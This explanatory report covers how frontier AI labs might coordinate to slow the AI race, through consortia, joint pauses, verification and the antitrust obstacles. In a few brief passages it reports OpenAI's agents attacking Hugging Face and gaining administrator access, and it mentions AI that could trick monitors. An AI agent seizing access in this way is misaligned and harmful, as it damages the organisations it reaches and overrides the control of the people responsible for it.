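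The consortium Young imagines would go further than Bengio's network or the companies' proposals. Its core members would continuously share their model weights, and an automatic system would expel a cheater within 72 hours of confirming a serious breach. The more labs contributed, the more a cheater would lose. But an expelled lab would keep the weights it had already copied. A lab could therefore wait for an especially good model to enter the pool, then leave and develop it alone.

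Bengio's network could use a milder form of this punishment by cutting a member off from future research. Under the companies' proposals, members would share so little that exclusion would hardly hurt them.

### Safety commitments under competition

Labs have weakened some safety commitments because of what rivals might do. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

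The original commitment was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an escape clause in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The next version extended this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards in 2026, but it turned some future ones, such as protecting model weights from state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry.

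Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now makes some of the company's commitments depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay development until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

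Neither commitment applies if Anthropic has a close rival with poor safeguards, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about these constraints to a promise that Anthropic would probably break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since an admission could have forced it to pause. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

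OpenAI had added a similar clause in April 2025, saying it "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that critics had singled out this clause. The conditions make the clause less permissive, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

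Agreements between OpenAI and Anthropic have also proved fragile. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, the companies dropped a deal to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. Ehsan sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. That goes too far, since the companies did test each other's models in 2025.

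Labs sometimes choose to slow down. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and Axios reported that OpenAI paused some model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI acted after a serious accident, and it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after disclosing the attack.

That weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Competition can keep a lab scaling at a pace its own senior staff think is dangerous.

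In June 2026, three months before Amodei called for companies to start slowing down, Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare describes this as a leading company publicly saying it is prepared to halt work on its most lucrative products. However, the statement does not bind Anthropic to slow or pause.

A joint pause would require several well-funded labs in different countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. Anthropic admits that the incentive to cheat quietly would be "enormous", because a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. It thinks a pause by one lab would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was in front.

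### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

The status of this promise is unclear, though OpenAI seems not to have formally withdrawn it. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside. But the charter was still on the company's website in June, and in September Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* found that its definition of AGI still stood.

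OpenAI may also now consider the promise irrelevant, because it applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally thought AGI had arrived. The launch materials did not show that the model met the charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Still, a company whose president believes it has already reached AGI is unlikely to decide that a rival is getting there first.

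Even a firm promise would have been hard to apply. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to success, even though saying yes would mean losing its independence. The charter also does not specify which project OpenAI would help if several were equally close.

If OpenAI did keep the promise, the race would have one fewer competitor, which should make it safer according to most of the results in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenAI's staff and computing power would strengthen the leading project, which could bring closer the single-developer control that a consortium is supposed to prevent.

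### Labs outside the agreement

An outsider can undermine even a well-designed agreement. Suppose the two labs in the game agree to share their prize, but a third lab shares nothing. The outsider has some chance of overtaking the members and taking the whole prize if both are cautious, but no chance if either is fast.

| Outsider's chance of overtaking two cautious labs | What each cautious lab expects | Share needed to keep both cautious |
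|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5 | 38% |
| 5% | 45.1 | 42% |
| 10% | 42.8 | 46% |
| 15% | 40.4 | 49% |
| 20% | 38.0 | more than half |

Once the outsider's chance exceeds about 16%, even an equal split of the prize would not keep the members cautious. At 20%, two cautious labs would expect 38 each. If one raced and they split the prize equally, they would expect 40 each, so both would want one of them to race.

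Outsiders have this effect only if they can exploit the members' caution. An outsider whose chance of winning did not depend on what the members did would reduce all their expected gains in the same proportion.

**Chinese labs.** US officials usually have China in mind when they reject a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reports. The argument is strongest if Chinese labs are close behind and would keep going at full speed. If they were six months behind, US labs working at half speed would lose their lead in a year and gain only six months for safety work. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would require a longer lead, slower progress in China or an agreement with it.

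Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, however. Chinese labs have trained models on the outputs of US models, so a slowdown in the United States would probably slow those labs somewhat too. Limits on chip supply would have a similar effect.

An agreement that included China would remove much of the problem, but the Council on Foreign Relations calls Anthropic's idea of a coordinated pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Young thinks separate American and Chinese blocs could plausibly form instead. Each bloc might keep its own members cautious, but the two would still have reason to race each other.

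Bringing in outside labs could also lower members' security costs. According to Anthropic's policy, developers under a credible common safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Every member still has to guard against theft by labs outside the regime.

Inviting a developer to join the consortium later does not affect the model weights it has already published. Anyone with enough computing power can continue training the model or remove its safeguards. Axios reports that US labs and officials fear China's open-weight models are closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government.

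A pause by the frontier labs would not stop people from improving models that are already public. The labs could still agree not to publish the weights of models above a certain capability, and they would gain some time if later advances needed much more computing power than most users have. An agreement would be least effective against dangers that existing open models can cause. Those models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used one to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents.

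A law like the one Amodei proposes could compel US companies that do not join the consortium to follow the same rules, though it could not reach Chinese labs. Without such a law, some of these companies could benefit from the members' caution by taking customers who want the newest models or hiring researchers who are tired of waiting.

An agreement between companies also does not prevent their staff from starting new ones. Amodei, for example, was a researcher at OpenAI before he led Anthropic. Young admits that the 2025 model deals poorly with new developers, and that one that refused to cooperate could defeat the whole arrangement. But a newcomer would need enormous computing power, so suppliers of chips and data centres might notice it early.

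Bengio's network is meant as insurance against companies or countries that refuse to join, so it would not collapse if some did. But its labs would have to keep up with the most capable outsiders, which could push the network into the kind of race Bengio wants to avoid.

### Competition that raises standards

Competition can also improve safety. Askell and colleagues explain that customers who can recognise a safer product may pay more for it, and that a company known for accidents loses business. Like AI developers, drug companies benefit from reaching the market early, but they do not usually compete by cutting safety tests, because regulation, lawsuits and lost sales make unsafe products expensive.

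The spread of policies like Anthropic's is the best evidence for the race to the top that Amodei hopes for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have them. Anthropic (2026) adds that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons, and that the policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

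Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better than Anthropic's own and would cost no more to implement. The promise is useful, but it illustrates that cheap measures are more likely to spread than those that delay a profitable model. A lab has little to lose by copying a cheap filter or publishing a similar policy. It has much more to lose by delaying a model, and Anthropic does not promise to do so to match a rival's improvement.

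Anthropic concedes that its original strategy partly failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but some results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended.

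Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers, may also be more than any one company can manage, in which case a single lab could not set an example by adopting them.

Customers cannot easily reward safety, because even experts struggle to judge how safe an AI system is. Many of the people an AI disaster would harm are not customers. Competition therefore does the most to prevent faults that users notice, such as a chatbot leaking their data, and the least to prevent rare catastrophes.

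Askell and colleagues find a more promising precedent in the US nuclear industry, where the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and spreads good practice among the companies that run them. It is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. One possible reason is the institute's agreement with a government regulator that can monitor its programme and impose meaningful penalties.

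## The costs of deciding and checking together

Coordination would be difficult even if every lab wanted the agreement to work and none meant to cheat. The members would still have to divide costs and gains, agree on thresholds, protect their trade secrets, act quickly and check each other's compliance. Bengio's network would have more to divide, because it might pool money and chips as well as research. The companies' 2026 proposals leave each company with its own resources, so the main difficulties would be agreeing on thresholds and checking compliance.

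### How the costs grow with membership

If every pair of labs needs its own agreement, *n* labs need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements, which is 6 for four labs and 45 for ten. A central body would reduce this to one agreement per lab, but every lab would still have to accept the body's rules.

Suppose each member independently has a 0.9 chance of approving a proposal.

| Rule | Chance of approval with 4 members | Chance of approval with 10 members |
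|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 66% | 35% |
| Two-thirds majority | 95% | 99% |
| Simple majority | 95% | over 99% |

Members could usually revise a failed proposal and vote again. If each member's chance of approving stayed the same in every round, four members would need about 1.5 rounds on average to reach unanimity, and ten would need about 2.9. But an agreement contains many decisions. Four labs that needed unanimity on a test, a threshold, an auditor, a penalty and a budget would approve all five at the first attempt only 12% of the time. Labs with similar interests would often object to the same things, which would make unanimity somewhat more likely than calculated here.

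Majority voting makes decisions much easier, but the losing side has to accept the result. The leading lab might have to stop a lucrative training run because slower rivals voted for a halt, or a cautious lab might have to accept a run that it thinks could end in disaster.

Weighted voting gives more influence to members that contribute more, so the largest labs have more reason to join. But a lab's influence does not always match its share of the votes. Suppose four labs have 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of the votes. Under a simple majority, the largest lab wins with any one partner and loses only if the other three unite, so the lab with 10% has as much influence as the lab with 30%. If decisions need two-thirds, nothing can pass without the largest lab. Weighting votes by revenue or computing power could therefore give a veto to the lab the consortium most needs to restrain.

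### Dividing costs and gains

The lab with the most to sell loses the most from a pause. Suppose a pause would cost this leader 30 and each of three followers 5, and each of the four labs values the added safety at 15. Together the labs would gain 60 and lose 45, but only the leader would be worse off, by 15. If each follower paid the leader 5, the leader would break even and each follower would still be 5 better off.

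The leader would probably ask for more than that, since the followers could pay up to 10 each. The labs would also have to agree on the numbers, and honest estimates of what a lost lead is worth could differ enormously. Sematech had an easier task because it based its dues on semiconductor sales, which can be counted.

### Agreeing on thresholds

Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by then, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

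METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic could continue if a consortium's rule were to stop when the best estimate reached 2, but not if the rule were to stop as soon as 2 was a realistic possibility. The members would need to agree in advance on how to treat uncertainty as well as on the threshold. They might also disagree about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI.

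### The coordinated pausing scheme

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published the most detailed plan for a joint pause in 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
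3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. The developers resume work once they have met certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could stall at the first two steps because Alaga and Schuett do not define what counts as a failure. They want a high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but not one so high that a dangerous model passes. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. This shows broad support for pausing, but the labs would still have to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to require it.

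The third step depends on which models count as similar. Two models might be similar in size, design, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett leave the test of similarity to later research. Anyone applying such a test would need to see confidential details of both models.

The investigation could take a long time, because existing techniques may not make the model safe. The other developers would probably want to resume before the one whose model failed does. They might also keep improving their algorithms on small models during the pause. Once they could use more computing power again, these improvements could together cause a sudden jump in capability, so the rules would have to slow research as well as release.

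Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who runs it.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who decides when to resume | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; it relies on whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | Developers run lenient tests, or public attention fades |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together | They cannot agree on a contract, or one pays the penalty and continues |
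| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | Developers refuse to give one organisation so much power |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator, advised by the auditor | Legislators take too long, or companies weaken the law |

The voting problems described above would affect the pausing agreement most, because its members would have to decide together when to end each pause. A mutual auditor would avoid these problems by making the decision itself. It would also apply the same tests to every lab and could compare confidential models without showing them to competitors. Alaga and Schuett consider the auditor version particularly promising, though they think the law should eventually require pausing.

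The developers would have to trust the auditor's judgment on decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. They might accept this only if their main competitors did too, so each might wait for the others to join first. Using several auditors would give developers more choice, but the auditors would have to agree on what counts as a failure.

The closest real example of a mutual auditor is the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The exercise shows that four rivals can admit the same evaluator. It was an assessment of risk, though, and the labs would concede much more by letting an evaluator stop a model.

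### Protecting trade secrets

The evidence that members need for checking may also help them overtake each other. For example, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions from METR's November report made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

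The second reason is important to a consortium that wants to slow development, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead. A member outside Anthropic could not tell which reason was behind a particular redaction and would have to trust METR, which had seen the evidence.

Labs could limit what an inspector learns. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors examine model weights in rooms with no network connection. An AI system could also read a lab's code and report only whether the lab broke the rules. Both methods protect secrets, but the other members learn little more than whether the lab complied. Auditors also become another target for thieves, and they are unlikely to be as well protected as the largest labs.

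The labs in Bengio's network would have fewer secrets from each other, but each new member would make it harder to keep their shared advances from outsiders.

### Acting quickly

A slow decision can defeat the purpose of an agreement even if the decision is right. If AI is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, a committee that takes three months to decide will face almost as much change as it previously would have in six months. Forethought fears that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors, or make it so incompetent that AI takes over.

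Emergencies allow far less time. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access in less than 13 hours. A vote among company boards could hardly have stopped them. A consortium could let its auditor, or any two members, order a three-day halt that would lapse unless a majority extended it. A false alarm would be expensive, but the halt would be brief. For slower dangers, agreeing on thresholds in advance would save time because the members would have debated them before the test results arrived.

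### What members can check

Large training runs are the easiest activity to check because they need many chips, a lot of electricity and large data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that with enough political will and some cooperation from the countries being inspected, countries could probably verify many agreements, even if they needed to do so very soon. It warns that verification is harder when algorithms improve, when training is spread over many sites, and when owners try to hide what their chips are doing.

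Most of this research concerns treaties between states, which is a harder problem. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance and finds that secret data centres are the greatest difficulty. A consortium of well-known companies would mostly check sites it already knew about.

| Activity | How members could check it | What they could miss |
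|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Count chips, inspect data centres and review training code | Undeclared data centres |
| Staff conduct | Use resident auditors, interviews and protected whistleblowers | Work that staff keep from the auditors |
| Algorithmic advances | Have AI review code and the methods used in large runs | Experiments on a few chips |
| Use of AI for research | Monitor what internal models are asked and what they produce | Models on unmonitored chips, and how much they speed up research |

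Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Evaluators embedded at AI labs could similarly attend meetings and question staff. Whistleblowers are another inexpensive source of information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A consortium could fund similar rewards from members' dues.

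Algorithmic advances are much harder to detect. Scher cites a 2025 study of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. That is about 10^21 operations in total, a hundred-thousandth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

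However, a lab gains little from an algorithm without using it in a large model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers have to test them on more chips. Inspectors could therefore look for unfamiliar methods in the code of large training runs. This could stop a lab from using a new algorithm on monitored chips, though it would not detect the research that produced it.

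Internal use of AI is also hard to assess from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that checks on public products would not reveal unsafe research conducted with unreleased systems. Monitoring computing power would not be enough either. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic, so capping that growth would have done little to prevent it.

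Asking staff is a poor substitute. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. By November, users of Anthropic's best internal model were reporting on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the speed-up METR estimated. Reported productivity and speed-up are different measures, and a consortium that relied on staff reports to judge the speed-up could get it badly wrong.

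Automated monitoring would give better evidence, and Scher considers it the best method for organisations that have declared themselves. The AI reviewer would have to be competent and hard to trick. The other members would also need proof that the lab had used it on everything, which no one can yet provide easily.

### How long checking stays affordable

Even honest members would have to pay for monitoring, because none of them could otherwise be sure that the others were complying. The cost could rise during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to stop advancing AI capabilities when one is six months behind the other. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so the later the follower secretly resumed work, the faster it would catch up and the less time the leader would have to respond.

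In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. As that time shrinks, the monitoring needed to deter the follower from breaking the pause rises in roughly inverse proportion. At 18.9 months into the pause, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the necessary monitoring reaches about 1.74 times its original level. It then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

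Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unaffordable from the start. The limit would be 25.5 months if both countries verifiably carried out safety research during the pause, because cooperation would then be worth more to them.

These results depend on assumed numbers and are not forecasts. The mechanism may cause more trouble for labs than for countries, since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and have similar resources. If the follower in the example had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two sides could afford, other things being equal. But companies in the same country might be much cheaper to inspect than foreign governments.

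### Intelsat, CERN and ITER

Governments have shared expensive technology before, using very different decision rules.

| Organisation | How members contribute | How they decide | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Capital and charges for use | Votes weighted by use, with extra support for important decisions | Global satellite coverage five years after its founding |
| CERN | Money, mainly according to national income | One vote per state; a simple majority for most decisions | Decades of joint research, including the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 |
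| ITER | Mostly parts that members build themselves | Unanimity on the most important matters | Long delays and large cost overruns |

Intelsat, which its founders set up in two years, is the best example of a quick agreement with a dominant member. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes and that its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such decisions but not block them.

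In practice, most decisions were unanimous. The allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US vote at 40%. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI copies this approach, with a final settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Putting off the hardest questions makes it easier to start, but a lab that gains a decisive lead in the meantime may see no reason to renegotiate.

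Intelsat's members mostly wanted to use the satellites and were not rival manufacturers. A US company managed the system, and contractors built it. The Europeans also knew they could not build a competing network at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each already have their own product and could carry on alone, so they have a stronger bargaining position than Intelsat's smaller members had.

More than 20 states run the CERN laboratory together without needing unanimity for every decision. Its council gives each member one vote, however much it pays. Budgets generally need a two-thirds majority, and admitting a new member requires unanimity. The arrangement has survived delays to large projects, including the Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008, about three years late.

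CERN's members have much less to fear from each other than AI companies do. CERN publishes its results and does no military work, and no member state loses customers if an experiment stops. A company with billions in revenue would be unlikely to accept having the same vote as a small start-up. CERN is a better precedent for the open safety research that Bengio wants universities to do than for his secret network.

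ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows how expensive it can be to divide work among partners. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts. This lets every member's industry learn to build the technology, but parts from different countries have to fit together. South Korea and Europe are both making sections of the vacuum vessel, and in 2022 the project found that some of them needed repairs before workers could weld them together.

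When ITER's members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. Cost estimates have since risen to more than €20 billion, and a 2024 plan moved the start of research to 2034. The shared design is only one cause, since nobody had built a fusion reactor of this kind before and the pandemic also delayed the work.

The comparison with ITER is weakest for labs that train separate models, since a delay at one would not leave the others waiting for a part. It is stronger if the labs pool chips or divide one large training run. ITER's members also have no fusion business to lose, so they can tolerate delays that would make a company leave a consortium. Bengio's network could avoid some of ITER's problems by collecting contributions in money and letting each lab buy what it needs, but governments would then be less sure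 that their own industries would benefit.

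## Antitrust law and the charge that a consortium is a cartel

Competition law may forbid an agreement that rival labs can check and enforce. The risk is greatest for the companies' 2026 proposals, because competing firms would agree on how fast to improve the products they sell. Bengio's proposed labs would face less risk because they would sell little and would share research on terms negotiated by governments. But their non-profit status would not exempt them. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), a non-profit that runs US college sport, lost a Supreme Court antitrust case in 1984 over its limits on televised football.

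### The two tests of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They use two tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves. The plaintiff has to prove that competitors made the agreement, and the court will not consider whether it did any good. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing markets and restricting output as the standard examples. If two labs agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price, they would probably break the law even if they spent all the extra income on safety research.

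Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason. They consider an agreement's purpose and effects, and weigh its benefits for competition, such as better or cheaper products, against the harm. Labs would have a much better chance under this test, but might spend years in court before they knew the result.

Neither test applies without an agreement. A lab that slows down independently does not break Section 1, and neither do labs that only watch and imitate each other. Felstead illustrates the difference between independent action and an agreement with OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and start assisting it. OpenAI can stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help. The two companies might then have an agreement that takes one of them out of the market.

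The Justice Department, the FTC, state governments and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their loss. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $20 each, their loss would be $200 million and the labs would owe them $600 million.

### Four agreements between labs

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
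|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Revealing prices, customer data or release dates |
| Joint safety research | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Agreeing which lab will serve which customers |
| Common release standard | Usually rule of reason | Shutting out rivals, or setting a shared delay |
| Joint limit on pace | Possibly illegal per se | Binding promises with penalties |

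Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. When labs share test methods, the main danger is that they also reveal their commercial plans. For example, a lab that tests a competitor's unreleased model may be able to guess when it will go on sale. Joint research becomes riskier if the labs start to specialise. Two labs could sensibly agree that each will work on safety for one kind of customer, but if they also agreed to stay out of each other's markets, they would be dividing up customers.

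A common release standard is harder to classify under antitrust law. Standards often help customers compare products, so courts usually judge them under the more lenient rule of reason. But *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the aicentral newsletter, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass it.

A standard that includes a waiting period is even riskier. Just Security describes companies that might want to give the US government more than the 30 days it has requested to review new models. A company that gave 90 days on its own could lose customers to faster rivals. The companies could avoid this by all agreeing to give 90 days, but they would then be jointly keeping their products off the market.

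### Why a limit on pace looks like a restriction of output

Labs that agreed to slow down would hold back better models, much as a cartel holds back supply, and their customers might pay the same subscription price for an older model. Calling the agreement a safety measure would not help the labs much. Holland & Knight explains that courts would treat a collective promise to slow development very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each lab sets its own timetable.

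The antitrust risk would also depend on how a pause is designed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies the law to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because each lab decides for itself. A contract between the labs carries the most legal risk. Separate contracts between each lab and a single auditor are easier to defend, particularly if the auditor applies objective tests, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. A pause required by law would not break antitrust law.

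A promise by the labs to slow down is more likely to hold if it is binding and comes with inspections and penalties, but all of these help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Cautious lawyers would therefore steer the labs towards vague promises, which are the easiest to break.

A court might still choose the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in the football case because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they can play each other. Labs could hardly make that argument, since they already sell frontier models without a joint limit on pace. Their better argument is that courts have no experience with this kind of agreement, which judges sometimes also give as a reason not to condemn one automatically.

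### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to defend their agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended an ethical rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so an industry could not justify a restraint in court by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

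The labs' argument for a joint limit on pace is very similar. They could perhaps prove that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and still lose, because the rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe is a different kind of benefit. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevents courts from weighing that benefit against harm to competition.

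Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and would mostly fall on people outside any transaction. Harm to outsiders does not distinguish AI very well, since a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so the labs would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger. Alternatively, they could argue that an agreement improves their products, for example because customers buy more AI when they trust it. That would be a reasonable defence of a common release standard but a weak one for a limit on the pace of development.

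### The partial protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures and to organisations that develop standards. Participants that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss. In the example of the 10 million subscribers, a covered venture would owe $200 million instead of $600 million.

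The Act would probably cover labs that signed a contract to design safety tests or compare results. It protects only people making or carrying out a contract, so it would be less useful to researchers who need to warn a competitor within hours. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a joint pause.

Labs can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they act. The department can reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intentions and does not stop anyone else from suing. The procedure often takes months, according to Just Security. Felstead suspects that labs have avoided it because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than if they had not asked.

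Until December 2024, the labs could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" for collaborations that were unlikely to do harm. One zone covered firms with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research if at least three independent groups were doing comparable work. Neither would suit a consortium of frontier labs very well, because adding more of the leading labs would help it prevent a race but make it less likely to qualify.

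The agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they were out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the FTC and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees his dissent as a sign that the FTC might be willing to write new guidelines. The agencies opened a public inquiry into replacing the old ones in February 2026 but had issued nothing by July, according to aicentral.

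Some public comments propose protections that would cover much AI safety work. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, proposes safe harbours for research, safety testing, technical standards and some exchanges of information. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, worries that firms will abandon useful projects if they cannot tell whether the projects are legal. But he would exclude "naked" agreements on output, meaning those with no other joint project behind them, so even his proposal might not protect an agreement among labs to limit the pace of AI development.

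### Felstead's proposals and a bill in Congress

Felstead would keep antitrust law in force for AI companies but make several narrow changes:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow joint pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.
- It could exempt exchanges of information about frontier AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
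- The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for safety research, or at least promise to judge it by the rule of reason.
- The Justice Department could invite labs to request business reviews.

He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He also suggests further study of the Defense Production Act. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and may give companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

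Guidelines would be quicker than legislation but would protect the labs less. They show how federal agencies intend to enforce the law, and a new administration can change them. Courts may find them persuasive, but private plaintiffs and state governments can still sue. The government's experience with cybersecurity supports using both guidelines and legislation. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing technical information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain enough that Congress passed an exemption 20 months later.

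A bill introduced in July 2026 by two Democrats and two Republicans would go further than that exemption. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect labs that share information about certain severe risks or jointly delay developing or releasing a model because of them. The risks include theft by hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human oversight of AI.

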